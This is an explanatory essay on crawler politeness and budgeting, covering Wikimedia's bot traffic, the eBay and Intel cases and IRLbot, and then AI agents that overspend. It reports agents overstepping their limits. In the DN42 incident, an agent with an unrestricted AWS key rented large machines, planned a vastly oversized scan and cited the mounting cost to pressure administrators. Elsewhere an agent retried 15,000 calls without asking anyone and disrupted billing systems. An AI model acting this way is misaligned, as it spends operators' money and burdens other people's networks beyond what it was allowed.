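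Google calculates both limits per hostname, so www.example.com and code.example.com have separate budgets. Two hostnames on one small machine could each use a full budget, which is the shared-machine problem that Olston and Najork describe. The problem should be less serious for Google's crawler, because both budgets should fall once the machine slows down.

### Wikimedia's expensive visitors

These measures don't protect a server from crawlers whose operators don't use them. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views on the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. If the two percentages are comparable, a page view by a bot was about 3.4 times as likely to be resource-intensive as one by a person.

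The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers. If the nearest centre has no copy, the request goes on to a core data centre, which uses more of the Foundation's resources. When a thousand people in one region read the same article, usually only the first request makes the longer trip. When a crawler makes the same number of requests, each for a different article that nobody there has read lately, all of them make that trip.

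Requests also differ in how much the server has to compute and send. Running a search takes more work than sending a stored page, which is one reason to follow Koster's advice that robots should leave search forms alone. A video can be thousands of times larger than a page of text. A limit on connection time, like Google's, reflects some of these differences, which a limit on requests per second can't do.

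The Wikimedia Foundation felt the effect of crawlers when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle, but many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and a few of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour. People caused that surge, but Mueller and colleagues blame crawlers for using up the spare capacity that should have absorbed it. Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting images for AI models.

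Commenting on the article, an editor named HaeB objected that the Foundation had given image collectors no polite alternative. Anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, but the Foundation had not published a bulk copy of its images for over a decade. Its new policy for robots, announced that April, allows two media downloads at a time and a combined 25 megabits per second. If the average file is 3 megabytes, a crawler that follows the policy will need more than four years to collect all 144 million files. Mueller replied that the bots were also scraping material already available in bulk, and that companies probably want a tool that works on every site, not one specific to Wikimedia. Both points seem right, and if the Foundation published a bulk copy of the images, it would at least learn how many of the crawlers would use it.

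The 65% figure was a minimum because Mueller and colleagues told bots from people by checking which visitors ran JavaScript, the code in a page that a browser normally executes, and some bots run it too. heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that the Foundation later re-examined its figures for May and June 2025 and found that many apparent readers had been bots designed to look like people.

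Other sites have had similar trouble and have fewer staff to deal with it. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (2025) found that bots were disrupting many, but not all, online collections, and that most collections did not recognise the bot traffic until it affected their sites. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes the same problem at open-source software projects, which cannot practically sue the crawlers' operators.

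### Crawlers and agents in 2026

Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to Cloudflare figures compiled in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). For web pages alone, leaving out images and other files, PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* cites a Cloudflare figure of 57.4% from June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would not overtake people until 2027. The share is probably higher for pages because a person's browser loads dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while many bots load only the page.

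Training is still the largest single purpose of AI crawling. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) attributes 47.6% of AI crawlers' requests to collecting training data, 8.3% to search and 3.7% to fetching pages live for a user. Cloudflare relabelled these categories twice within a few months, so comparisons with earlier quarters are unreliable.

Live fetching, in which a bot visits a page because someone has asked a chatbot a question, is the kind of crawling closest to what AI agents do. Cloudflare, which calls it "user action" crawling, reported that it increased more than 15-fold during 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, the volume followed the working week and dropped over the summer, when students were on holiday.

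Crawler politeness rules fit this traffic badly. Koster could ask what the rush was because nobody was waiting for his readers' robots, but a user is waiting for the agent. If an agent waited ten times as long as its last download took, it would pause for five seconds after a page that took half a second. A delay inside each agent also barely reduces the total number of requests a site receives. An agent that reads five pages is well within any sensible limit, but a million people who ask about the same news story can send a site five million requests.

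A company that fetches pages for all its users through one service could give each site a single queue, as Mercator did, and save copies of popular pages so that later users need no new request. Agents that run separately on their users' own computers have no shared queue.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

A 1999 dispute between eBay and Bidder's Edge also concerned small loads that add up. Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search more than a hundred auction sites, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The two companies tried to agree on a licence but failed, apparently because they disagreed about how Bidder's Edge would collect the data. eBay wanted it to query the site only when a user searched, while Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the whole site repeatedly and build its own database, which made searches faster and let it alert users to changes.

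When the talks broke down, eBay blocked 169 IP addresses that it believed Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, which forward requests so that they seem to come from a different address. eBay sued, and in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Whyte had to decide whether to stop the crawling before a trial.

Bidder's Edge put a small load on eBay's servers, about 100,000 requests a day, or a little more than one per second. eBay estimated that this was at most 1.53% of the requests it received and 1.10% of the data it sent, while Bidder's Edge estimated 1.11% and 0.70%. eBay could not point to any disruption or extra cost. The $45,323 to $61,804 it claimed was a proportional share of what it spent on its systems. eBay compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check the prices. Whyte found the comparison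 inappropriate because the robots would make up less than 2% of the customers, and the other customers would never see them.

The judge granted the injunction anyway, because if Bidder's Edge could continue, other auction search sites would have every reason to copy it, and together they could slow eBay's system or bring it down. At 1.5% each, 20 such crawlers would account for 30% of the load. He barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy eBay's auction database without written permission, and required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the order proved wrong. In the terms used for agents, he withdrew a permission instead of setting a rate limit, although the harm he described depended entirely on the amount of load. The case ended when Bidder's Edge closed its service and the companies settled.

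Whyte went beyond that argument when he wrote that Bidder's Edge had deprived eBay of the capacity it used, however little, and that the law recognised no right to use someone else's property in this way. Taken on its own, this reasoning would make almost any unwanted request unlawful.

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California rejected this reading in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails to thousands of Intel employees over 21 months, criticising how the company treated its staff. The emails did not damage or slow Intel's computers, and the court held that using someone's computer system without permission is not a trespass to personal property unless it harms the system or threatens to. The court accepted the eBay decision as an example of threatened harm, because eBay's servers would probably have been impaired if many others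 had crawled the site in the same way, but it saw no sign that others would send mass emails to Intel's employees as Hamidi had.

After *Hamidi*, a crawler operator's liability for trespass in California depends partly on how many others are likely to do the same thing, which the operator can't control and may not know. The court also refused to count the time Intel's staff spent trying to block the emails, because otherwise any victim could create an injury just by trying to prevent one. On that reasoning, a site such as Wikipedia could base a claim on crawlers slowing its pages, but not on the hours its engineers spend blocking them.

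### How sites enforce limits themselves

Lawsuits are slow, so most sites rely on their own defences. Many begin with robots.txt. Search Engine Journal reports that in a Cloudflare analysis of nearly 3,900 large sites, owners blocked AI crawlers more often than any others, with GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot blocked the most. Because robots.txt only works on crawlers that obey it, the server itself has to refuse requests from the rest.

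As eBay discovered, a determined operator can evade an IP address block by switching to new addresses, and a site that blocks a shared proxy also blocks the ordinary customers who use it. Blocking by name is even easier to evade, since any program can use the name Googlebot.

Signed identities are meant to stop impostors from using a bot's name. The bot's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the private key. The site checks the signature, so an impostor can't use the name without stealing the private key. Cloudflare and other companies are promoting one such scheme, Web Bot Auth. Signatures let a site set one allowance for all of an operator's requests, however many IP addresses they come from, but they don't make a bot limit its own request rate.

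Wikimedia has begun to tie allowances to identity without requiring signatures. In March 2026, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced limits on requests to the Wikimedia Foundation's APIs, its interfaces for programs, because the automated load was still unsustainable. The Foundation planned low limits for anonymous requests from early March and higher ones for identified clients from early April. Approved bot accounts and clients that it knows well are exempt. Koster had asked robot authors to identify themselves as a courtesy, and under these rules those who do can also make more requests. The low limits apply to honest newcomers as well as bots in disguise, which is hard to avoid when the site can't tell them apart.

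Some sites charge crawlers for access. In 2025 Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", in which the server answers a crawler with code 402, "payment required", and a price, and the crawler can either agree to pay or go without the page. Wikimedia has sold access to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* argues that these deals come uncomfortably close to fencing off a shared resource for private gain, though it accepts that they can be read as cost recovery. Charging gives operators a reason to fetch less, which a rate limit alone does not. But a flat price per page, like any count of requests, treats all pages alike, even though a page that nobody has opened for months takes more of the site's resources to deliver than the day's most popular article.

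## How can a crawler share a budget among sites of unequal worth?

IRLbot, a research crawler at Texas A&M University, gave each domain its own budget and adjusted it during the crawl. Lee, Leonard and colleagues (2009) report in *IRLbot* that it collected 6.38 billion pages in 41 days on a single server in the summer of 2007. Mercator, which had made the largest earlier crawl with fully published methods, had collected 473 million.

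A uniform cap doesn't work at this scale because some legitimate sites are enormous. Yahoo reported 1.2 billion items on its own domain, and Blogspot claimed over 50 million users, each with a separate hostname. A cap high enough for Yahoo would have allowed every spam domain 1.2 billion pages too. At IRLbot's average speed of 1,789 pages per second, one such domain could have used almost eight days of the crawl.

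Having no cap is no better. In the team's early experiments, which fetched pages in the order they were found, a fast-branching site began to dominate the queue after three or four levels. Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, give the example of a spam domain where every page links to 1,000 invented hostnames. Three levels of such links add a billion addresses to the queue, so even a five-level depth limit would come too late. Some of the endless sites were link farms, which spammers build to raise a page's search ranking with huge numbers of links. Others were calendars or tests of web software, and some had no apparent purpose.

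IRLbot only had to decide which domains deserved thousands of downloads. It didn't have to recognise spam, because downloading a spam site with a handful of pages uses few resources, and a search engine can filter the site out later.

### Ten pages to begin with

IRLbot set its budgets with a method called STAR (Spam Tracking and Avoidance through Reputation). Every registered domain started with a budget of 10 pages per round of the crawl, shared among all its hostnames. As pages came in, the crawler counted how many other domains linked to each domain, so multiple links from the same domain counted only once.

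The 10,000 domains with the highest counts received larger budgets, which rose linearly from 10 pages per round at the bottom of the list to 10,000 at the top. The domain in 2,000th place, for example, had a budget of about 8,000 pages. All other domains stayed at 10.

Lee and colleagues called this formula conservative because they didn't know how well the method would work and wanted to explore many obscure domains. If all 33.8 million domains in the crawl had used their full budgets, the top 10,000 would have received about 13% of the pages in each round. A different formula could have given unpopular domains nothing, or even favoured them.

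STAR counted domains because spammers have to pay for them, whereas pages and hostnames cost almost nothing to create. The team compiled rules for where the paid part of a name begins, because a company buys amazon.com under .com but amazon.co.uk under .co.uk. They decided against counting IP addresses because some link farms had large blocks of them, which would have raised their rank, and because independent sites sharing an address would have counted as a single supporter.

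A later analysis of the same crawl supports this choice. Ahmed, Sparkman and colleagues, in *Around the Web in Six Weeks*, measured how often a link led to something the crawler hadn't seen before. Over the crawl, that rate fell by a factor of about 2 for pages, 15 for hostnames and 122 for domains. The curves they fitted to these figures imply that a crawler would never run out of new pages or hostnames, but would find only 1.6 million more domains beyond the 89 million it already knew. That estimate leaves out the new domains people register every day, but a spammer still has to buy each one.

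### Postponing links that exceed the budget

Most domains with few incoming links are merely obscure, and a domain's rank can rise during the crawl. IRLbot therefore kept the links that exceeded a domain's budget and tried them again later.

The team's first version had one queue for links within budget and another for the rest. Whenever the first queue was empty, the crawler read the whole second queue, moved the links that now fitted into the first, and wrote the others back. But the second queue kept growing, because the crawler found an average of 6.5 new addresses on each page it downloaded and used up only one. The longer the crawl lasted, the more the crawler had to reread each round to find a few usable links.

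The replacement was BEAST (Budget Enforcement with Anti-Spam Tactics), which sets up a separate queue for each of several future rounds. Suppose there are four queues, and a domain with a budget of 10 has 100 links waiting. The crawler puts 10 links in each queue and the other 60 in a backlog. It works through all four queues before it reads the backlog once and adds four more queues, which take another 40 links. The next time it reads the backlog, it adds eight queues.

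The backlog still grows, but so does the time between readings, so the work per round levels off. Over 100 rounds, the first version reads its backlog 100 times. A crawler that starts with one queue and keeps doubling the number reads it six times, after rounds 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. The table shows the disk speed each version needs to sustain 3,100 pages per second, according to Lee and colleagues' formulas.

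| Pages crawled | Rereading the backlog every round | Doubling the queues | Queues needed when doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.8 MB/s | 4.4 MB/s | 1 |
| 8 billion | 83 MB/s | 7.9 MB/s | 16 |
| 80 billion | 826 MB/s | 8.2 MB/s | 128 |

IRLbot had about 100 MB/s available for this job, so the first version would have reached its limit just short of 10 billion pages. With doubling, the requirement stays below 8.2 MB/s however long the crawl lasts, but some good pages wait longer. If a domain becomes popular just after the crawler has read the backlog, its links there remain until the next reading, and the interval between readings doubles each time.

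### One delay per site and another per machine

IRLbot normally waited 40 seconds between requests to the same host. This delay, like those of other crawlers, didn't protect machines that hold many sites. If a crawler visits each of 4,000 sites on one machine every 40 seconds, the machine receives 100 requests per second. Lee and colleagues found that such visits could easily crash a shared server. The pages they collected came from 117.6 million sites on 4.26 million IP addresses, an average of about 28 sites per address.

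IRLbot therefore also waited one second between requests to the same server, and fetched a page only after both delays had passed. The machine with 4,000 sites would then receive one request per second, so the crawler would visit each site about every 67 minutes. An AI agent can similarly overload a database if it follows a separate limit for each of ten services that all depend on that database.

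These delays threatened to stall the crawler. At one page every 40 seconds, it could download only 2,160 pages a day from each host, so links to the largest sites piled up in memory and crowded out links to other sites. To download 3,100 pages per second at that pace, a crawler needs pages waiting on at least 124,000 hosts at all times. Ahmed and colleagues report that IRLbot began to stall when it had pages waiting on fewer than 200,000 hosts.

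The team shortened the delays for high-ranked domains in proportion to their budgets because they didn't want to slow the whole crawl, ignore politeness or throw links away. Lee's (2008) master's thesis, *IRLbot*, gives the minimum delays as 10 seconds per host and a twentieth of a second per server. Without this change, a domain could have had a budget of 10,000 pages per round that it had no chance of using.

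The weakness of this rule is that it assumes popular domains have powerful servers. Many do, but a count of incoming links doesn't measure a server's capacity. Google's crawlers avoid this assumption by adjusting to how quickly each site responds.

### What IRLbot collected

IRLbot downloaded an average of 1.2 pages from domains with one incoming link, 68 from domains with two, and about 43,000 from domains with at least 512,000. It took fewer than 586 pages each from 90% of the domains it visited. The table shows some of the most popular domains.

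| Domain | Other domains linking to it | Pages downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| microsoft.com | 2,948,085 | 37,755 |
| google.com | 2,224,297 | 18,878 |
| yahoo.com | 1,998,266 | 70,143 |
| blogspot.com | 1,195,991 | 347,613 |
| wikipedia.org | 1,032,881 | 76,322 |
| w3.org | 933,720 | 9,817 |

Blogspot supplied nine times as many pages as Microsoft with fewer than half as many incoming links. The number of pages a site supplied also depended on how its links were arranged and how many hosts and servers it had. Blogspot's many hostnames probably helped, because the crawler could visit thousands of blogs while it waited to return to any one.

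Lee and colleagues saw the strong correlation between popularity and downloads as a success for STAR. But some correlation was inevitable at the top of the ranking, because the crawler calculated budgets from the same link counts used to measure popularity. The budgets also can't explain why downloads rose from 1.2 pages for domains with one incoming link to 68 for domains with two, since both had 10 pages per round. The crawler may have found more pages on the domains with two links, or found them earlier.

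The correlation also doesn't show whether the popular domains deserved their larger budgets. Lee and colleagues looked through the top 1,000 and judged most legitimate. In *Agnostic Topology-Based Spam Avoidance in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, Sparkman, Lee and Loguinov checked the ranking more systematically and found nine spam domains in the top 1,000, the first in 25th place. When they ranked the same domains by PageRank, the top 1,000 contained 49. PageRank divides each domain's support among all the domains it links to, which they think undervalues the most popular domains and lets spam compete with them.

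The full list of 10,000 domains with raised budgets looked worse. At the time, Google's browser toolbar rated pages from 0 to 10, and 448 of the domains had a zero. A zero doesn't prove that a site is spam, but 43% of the zero-rated domains that the researchers inspected by hand were spam. Many of the 448 belonged to a group connected with worldnews.com, which had divided its news pages among hundreds of domains, nearly all linking to one another.

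Spammers can create links of this kind cheaply. If 1,000 domains all link to each other, each has 999 incoming links. At the time, some .info domains cost $0.99 a year, so a spammer could have bought all 1,000 for $990. Ahmed and colleagues found that .info made up a larger share of IRLbot's pages than of Google's index, and attributed this to cheap spam domains. IRLbot had also taken too small a share from .edu and .gov, which have few domains, many of them highly ranked. Most domains had the same budget of 10 pages, so parts of the web with many domains received more in total.

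### Making reputation harder to fake

The Texas researchers addressed this by counting supporters two links away. If domain A links to B and B links to C, then A supports C, unless A also links to C directly. Domains in a group where every member links to every other therefore can't support each other. Cui and colleagues argue that a spammer would need millions of domains to compete with reputable sites on this measure, compared with thousands on the simpler one. The two-link measure ranked one spam domain in the top 1,000 and 32 zero-rated domains in the top 10,000.

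Counting supporters three links away worked badly. The little-known hotsiteskey.info had 15.6 million of them, while Google had 6.2 million. Hotsiteskey.info had obtained a link from adobe.com, so every supporter two links away from Adobe was three links away from hotsiteskey.info.

The exact two-link count took 70 hours on a four-core server, too long to repeat during a crawl. Cui and colleagues developed a sampling method that took 7.5 seconds to 11 minutes, depending on sample size, with an average error of about 1% or less for the top domains. They had not yet tried it in a live crawl.

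A better ranking of domains still treats all the pages on a domain alike. Blogspot's best and worst blogs, for example, shared one budget. Lee and colleagues doubted that ranking whole domains would keep out every type of spam, and suggested also ranking individual hosts and perhaps folders.

IRLbot also made no attempt to detect duplicates. Earlier studies had suggested that crawlers could skip 20% to 40% of the pages they downloaded, or 1.3 to 2.6 billion of IRLbot's. Like Gomes and Silva's crawler, IRLbot needed separate limits on time and file size. It gave up on 421,000 pages because no data arrived for a minute or the download took more than three minutes, and on 339,000 because they exceeded 4 megabytes.

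### Which ideas carry over to other agents?

An AI agent researching a market could start small too, with two searches for each new lead, so that it wastes no more than two on a worthless one. But the agent usually has to pursue a lead to find out whether it is any good, while IRLbot could learn about a domain from links elsewhere on the web. A domain with a budget of 10 could rise to the top 10,000 without the crawler downloading any more of its pages. If it takes five searches to see that a lead is valuable, an agent that stops at two will miss it, so the starting budget has to be large enough to produce some evidence.

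An operator who later raises the budget should base the increase on evidence that is hard to fake. Tests that the agent can't edit are better evidence than its own progress reports, which are as easy to produce as a spammer's pages. For the market research, the agent could count independent publishers instead of web pages, so that a hundred sites reprinting one press release count as one source. Faking can also get cheaper, as it did with $0.99 domains, and the operator may then have to change the measure.

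A badly chosen budget is easier to correct if work is postponed where possible instead of discarded. If IRLbot gave a good domain too small a budget, it still had the links. An agent can keep a list of the leads it didn't follow, with enough notes for someone to take them up later, but the list only helps if someone uses it. When IRLbot's crawl ended, about 35 billion of the 41.5 billion addresses it had found had still not been crawled, so for that crawl, postponing them had the same effect as discarding them.

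Crawlers are unusually well suited to postponing work. A waiting address took up about 110 bytes on IRLbot's disks, most pages would still be there the following week, and the crawler could download one page without needing the next. Many of an AI agent's tasks can't wait. If a customer needs an answer within a minute, a lead saved for tomorrow doesn't help. If an agent's budget runs out while it is halfway through moving a company's database to a new server, some orders may be on the old server and some on the new one, and the company may be unable to use either until the agent finishes.

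## How do AI agents come to overspend?

In May 2026, an AI agent set out to index DN42, a network where volunteers practise the routing methods used on the internet's backbone. Web crawlers do a similar job, but IRLbot initially allowed ten pages for an unfamiliar domain, whereas this agent started by renting five large cloud machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS). About a day later, its operator had a bill for $6,531.30.

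Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it because its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories. It said it had a deadline because its AWS key would expire the following week. It was told to read the registration guide and ask its operator for permission.

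The operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that quotes Lan Tian's account. The agent then applied to scan the network every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. It argued that machines this fast would finish each scan sooner, "ensuring my data gathering remains unobtrusive".

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that had full access to its operator's AWS account and rented five machines with 48 processors each, plus services to spread traffic between them. The agent set these up from a template, a file that lists everything AWS should create, and submitted it repeatedly, which created duplicates.

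The machines cost money while the agent was still waiting for DN42 to admit it. It told the administrators that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour", treating the cost as a reason for DN42 to hurry rather than a reason to switch them off. Members who disliked the plan began to waste the agent's tokens on purpose. They had it calculate how long its scan would take, and it ended up building a website about their "happiness levels". One member sent it to a trap page, but the agent recognised the text as random words, which an ordinary crawler can't do.

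The operator stopped the agent after the charge reached their card. AWS later cut the bill from more than $6,000 to $1,894. Members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work. The agent had a goal, a deadline and an unrestricted key, but apparently no limit on how many machines it could rent or how much it could spend.

The operator then promised to come back with a smaller agent, a restricted key and a limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key was a good idea. The rate limit would have protected DN42's members but not the operator, because a machine costs money even when it sends no traffic.

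### What a polite crawler would have done

DN42 has no rule against scanning. Lan Tian's post says scans are fairly common there and many members don't mind them. DN42's *Policies* ask people to announce a scan on the mailing list and let others opt out. Lan Tian adds that members use a reasonable request rate.

A crawler finds addresses by following links rather than trying every possible address. The agent instead proposed to scan a block of about 10³⁶ addresses. One member estimated that scanning a single standard subnet in that block would take on the order of a thousand years, even at 100 gigabits per second. The block contains 72 million billion such subnets, so adding machines could not have made the scan practical. A polite crawler could have started from DN42's registry, which records who holds which addresses, and from the network's daily copies of its routing table, which show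 the ranges in use.

It would also have started slowly. A new member typically gets 32 IPv4 addresses. At one small packet per second, a scanner could check ten services on each address in a little over five minutes. Doing this for a thousand members at once would take less than one megabit per second. The agent planned more than 100,000 times as much traffic, for a network where most members had connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second.

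Unlike Google's crawlers, the DN42 agent chose its top speed before measuring anything, and it paid for that capacity from the first hour.

### Khan's catalogue of 63 overruns

Most overruns are smaller and more ordinary than this one. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from between 2023 and April 2026 across 21 open-source projects, partly to test his own budget software.

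Khan looked for agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. He chose those with at least 1,000 stars, which users award like bookmarks, and either a budget setting or a bug report whose title mentioned overspending. He searched the projects' bug reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, he kept 110 that stated a loss, described a specific mechanism or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. These were the 63 overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

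A second person independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. The two labellers agreed on 89.4% of the entries, compared with about 35% expected by chance given how common each label was. Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement supports the four labels, but the figure of 63 comes from a separate sorting that relies more on Khan's judgement.

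Khan also sorted all 110 entries into eight mechanisms. The two raters reached a kappa of only 0.44 on this sorting, so the counts in the table are rough.

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | The agent repeats a step that keeps failing |
| Hidden costs | 22 | 9 | The software doesn't show what a run really costs |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 | The model rereads an ever longer conversation |
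| Growing storage | 13 | 5 | Stored data multiplies |
| No budget available | 12 | 6 | The software offers no working cap on total spending |
| Delegation | 11 | 6 | Subagents multiply the spending |
| Lost settings | 6 | 3 | The software drops an option meant for the model's provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | One file takes up a huge number of tokens |

The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported overspending, and searched those projects for failures. Nobody counted the runs that went well, so the 63 overruns could have come from a hundred thousand runs or ten billion. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but more people were using agents too, and Khan doesn't treat the rise as a trend.

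To check his selection, he took 20 popular agent projects without requiring any sign of overspending. He read 186 of their issues and found likely cases of overspending in 12 of the projects. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to his first sample. It is weaker evidence than the main catalogue, though, because only one person classified the issues and, for most of the likely cases, had seen only the title and first comment.

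Khan also found no case in which someone caught an overrun before any user had paid for it. That is unsurprising in a collection of bug reports, since people rarely report overruns that cost them nothing. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150. Larger losses are probably missing because a company that loses twenty times as much has little reason to describe it on a public website.

### Retry loops

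In a retry loop, a tool fails and returns an error message. The agent reads the message, changes something and calls the tool again. If the change doesn't address the cause, the tool fails again, and the agent continues until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit.

Retrying makes sense when a failure is temporary. If each attempt has an even chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. When the cause is permanent, such as a missing file, the chance is zero however often the agent tries. A cap of five attempts therefore prevents few successes when the failure is temporary, and it stops an endless loop when the failure is permanent. The cap has to cover the whole system, because retries multiply across layers. If the agent, its framework and its network library each make up to three attempts, a single step can produce 27 requests.

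Loops like this are harder to detect in an AI agent than in an ordinary program. A program usually repeats exactly the same request, but a language model may reword it each time, so a check for exact repeats fails, just as Mercator's fingerprints failed on pages that printed the time.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, September 2026) reports a much larger loss, described in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Google's security firm, Mandiant. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial company had set an agent to reconcile its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record without asking a person for help, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. No attacker was involved. The agent could also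 write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

Those figures come to about $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. A single conversation with a large model rarely produces calls that fast, so the agent was probably making many calls in parallel. A rate limit of one call per second would still have allowed 3,600 calls in an hour, costing about $12,000. A cap of 200 calls would have stopped the agent at less than $700. Neither limit would necessarily have prevented the disruption, since a few bad entries in a billing database may be enough to cause it.

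An agent can also loop when nothing has failed. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, waits for slow jobs to finish. In its goal mode, the software restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and the model has to keep checking the job to prove that it is still waiting. With each check, the model rereads a conversation of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 300,000 tokens per check and one check per minute, an hour's wait would use 18 million tokens. An ordinary program can wait for the same signal using almost no resources.

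Relux Works examined an archive of 3,808 Codex sessions and found that the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. On average, each of those sessions consumed about 72 times as many input tokens as a session without goal mode. Part of the difference may be useful work, because people probably choose goal mode for their longest tasks.

### Growing context

Rereading the conversation makes each round cost more than the last, even when an agent makes steady progress. The model also rereads its instructions and tool descriptions every round. If these take up *s* tokens and each round adds *t* more, then over *n* rounds the model reads

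*n*·*s* + *t*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the second grows with the square of that number. The table uses 20,000 tokens for *s*, 2,000 tokens for *t*, and Fable 5.2's input prices. It leaves out the cost of the model's output and any charge for storing text in the cache.

| Cap on rounds | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
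|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15 million | $9.20 | $0.78 |
| 50 | 3.55 million | $28.40 | $1.65 |
| 100 | 12.1 million | $96.80 | $4.14 |
| 200 | 44.2 million | $353.60 | $12.12 |

Doubling the cap from 100 to 200 rounds multiplies the largest possible bill by 3.7 without caching and by 2.9 with it. Both figures approach 4 as runs get longer. Caching only postpones the problem. In this example, after a little over 70 rounds, rereading old text has cost more than reading new text, even at the cached price. Growing context also makes retry loops worse, because every error message stays in the conversation and raises the price of the next attempt.

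This is why a cap on rounds is a poor substitute for a cap on spending. Khan found developers using round caps to limit spending, sometimes because their software had no spending cap. If a developer raises the limit from 100 rounds to 200 because an agent stopped just short of finishing, the second hundred rounds can cost up to 2.7 times as much as the first.

One remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the software caps the conversation at 100,000 tokens, 200 rounds can use at most 20 million tokens, not counting those used to write the summaries, and doubling the rounds only doubles that maximum. But a summary can omit something the agent needs later. A maintainer of smolagents, one of the projects in the catalogue, said his team had decided against shortening the record of an agent's steps because this "would introduce silent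 errors".

Compaction can also get stuck in a loop. Both of the catalogue's entries for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describe compaction loops, and one user spent $235 in four days. A loop can start when the summary is too long, so the software immediately tries to compact the conversation again.

A single item can lengthen a conversation as much as dozens of rounds do. Some software inserts images as text, using four characters for every three bytes. A one-megabyte photograph then becomes about 1.3 million characters, or 330,000 tokens at the usual four characters per token, and the harness resends it every round. In one of Khan's cases, a single image caused a 31-fold overflow of the space available for the conversation. In another, a second model that monitored the agent's work read up to 2 million tokens in one call, so monitoring became a major expense.

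### Costs the operator doesn't see

A budget in tokens or money depends on an accurate count, and 22 of the catalogue's entries involve costs that the software hid or failed to show. This can happen with streaming, where the provider sends the model's reply piece by piece and reports the number of tokens at the end. If the harness cancels a reply halfway, the report may never arrive, and a program that adds up the reports will treat that reply as free. If a quarter of the spending goes unreported, a $10 cap takes effect at $13.33 of actual spending, and if no reports arrive, it never takes effect.

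Reasoning tokens cause a similar problem. Khan points out that some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the developer's limit on output doesn't cover. An operator who estimates a call's maximum cost from that limit will therefore guess too low.

Lost settings are even less visible, because the developer passes an option correctly but the agent software drops it, without an error message, before the request reaches the provider. If the lost option was the one that turned on caching, the 100-round run in the table would cost about $97 instead of $4, and the agent's answers would look the same. An operator would notice only by comparing the bill with an estimate made in advance.

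Maintainers often fix these bugs quickly, and Khan describes several that they fixed within two days of the first report. By then, at least one user had paid for the mistake, which is a good reason to set a spending cap even on software with no known bugs.

### Delegation

When an agent delegates, its subagents can spend money at the same time, which makes a shared budget hard to check. For example, an agent with $1 left might start ten subagents. Each sees a balance of $1 and begins a call that costs $0.80. The balance was correct each time a subagent checked it, but the ten calls cost $8 in total. Khan's 11 delegation entries include race conditions like this.

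Delegation can also save money, because each subagent starts with a short conversation. With the figures from the table, one agent reads 12.1 million tokens over 100 rounds, while five subagents that split the same work into 20 rounds each read 4.1 million in total. The saving disappears if the subagents repeat each other's work or stay active for a long time. If each of the five runs for 100 rounds, they read 60.5 million tokens in total.

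A developer who writes as rulestack describes such a run in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (2026). A single prompt kept the agent working for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, or about 106 million each. Under the assumptions in the table, a subagent reaches that total after 315 rounds, or one every four and a half minutes, so it could use that many tokens without anything going wrong.

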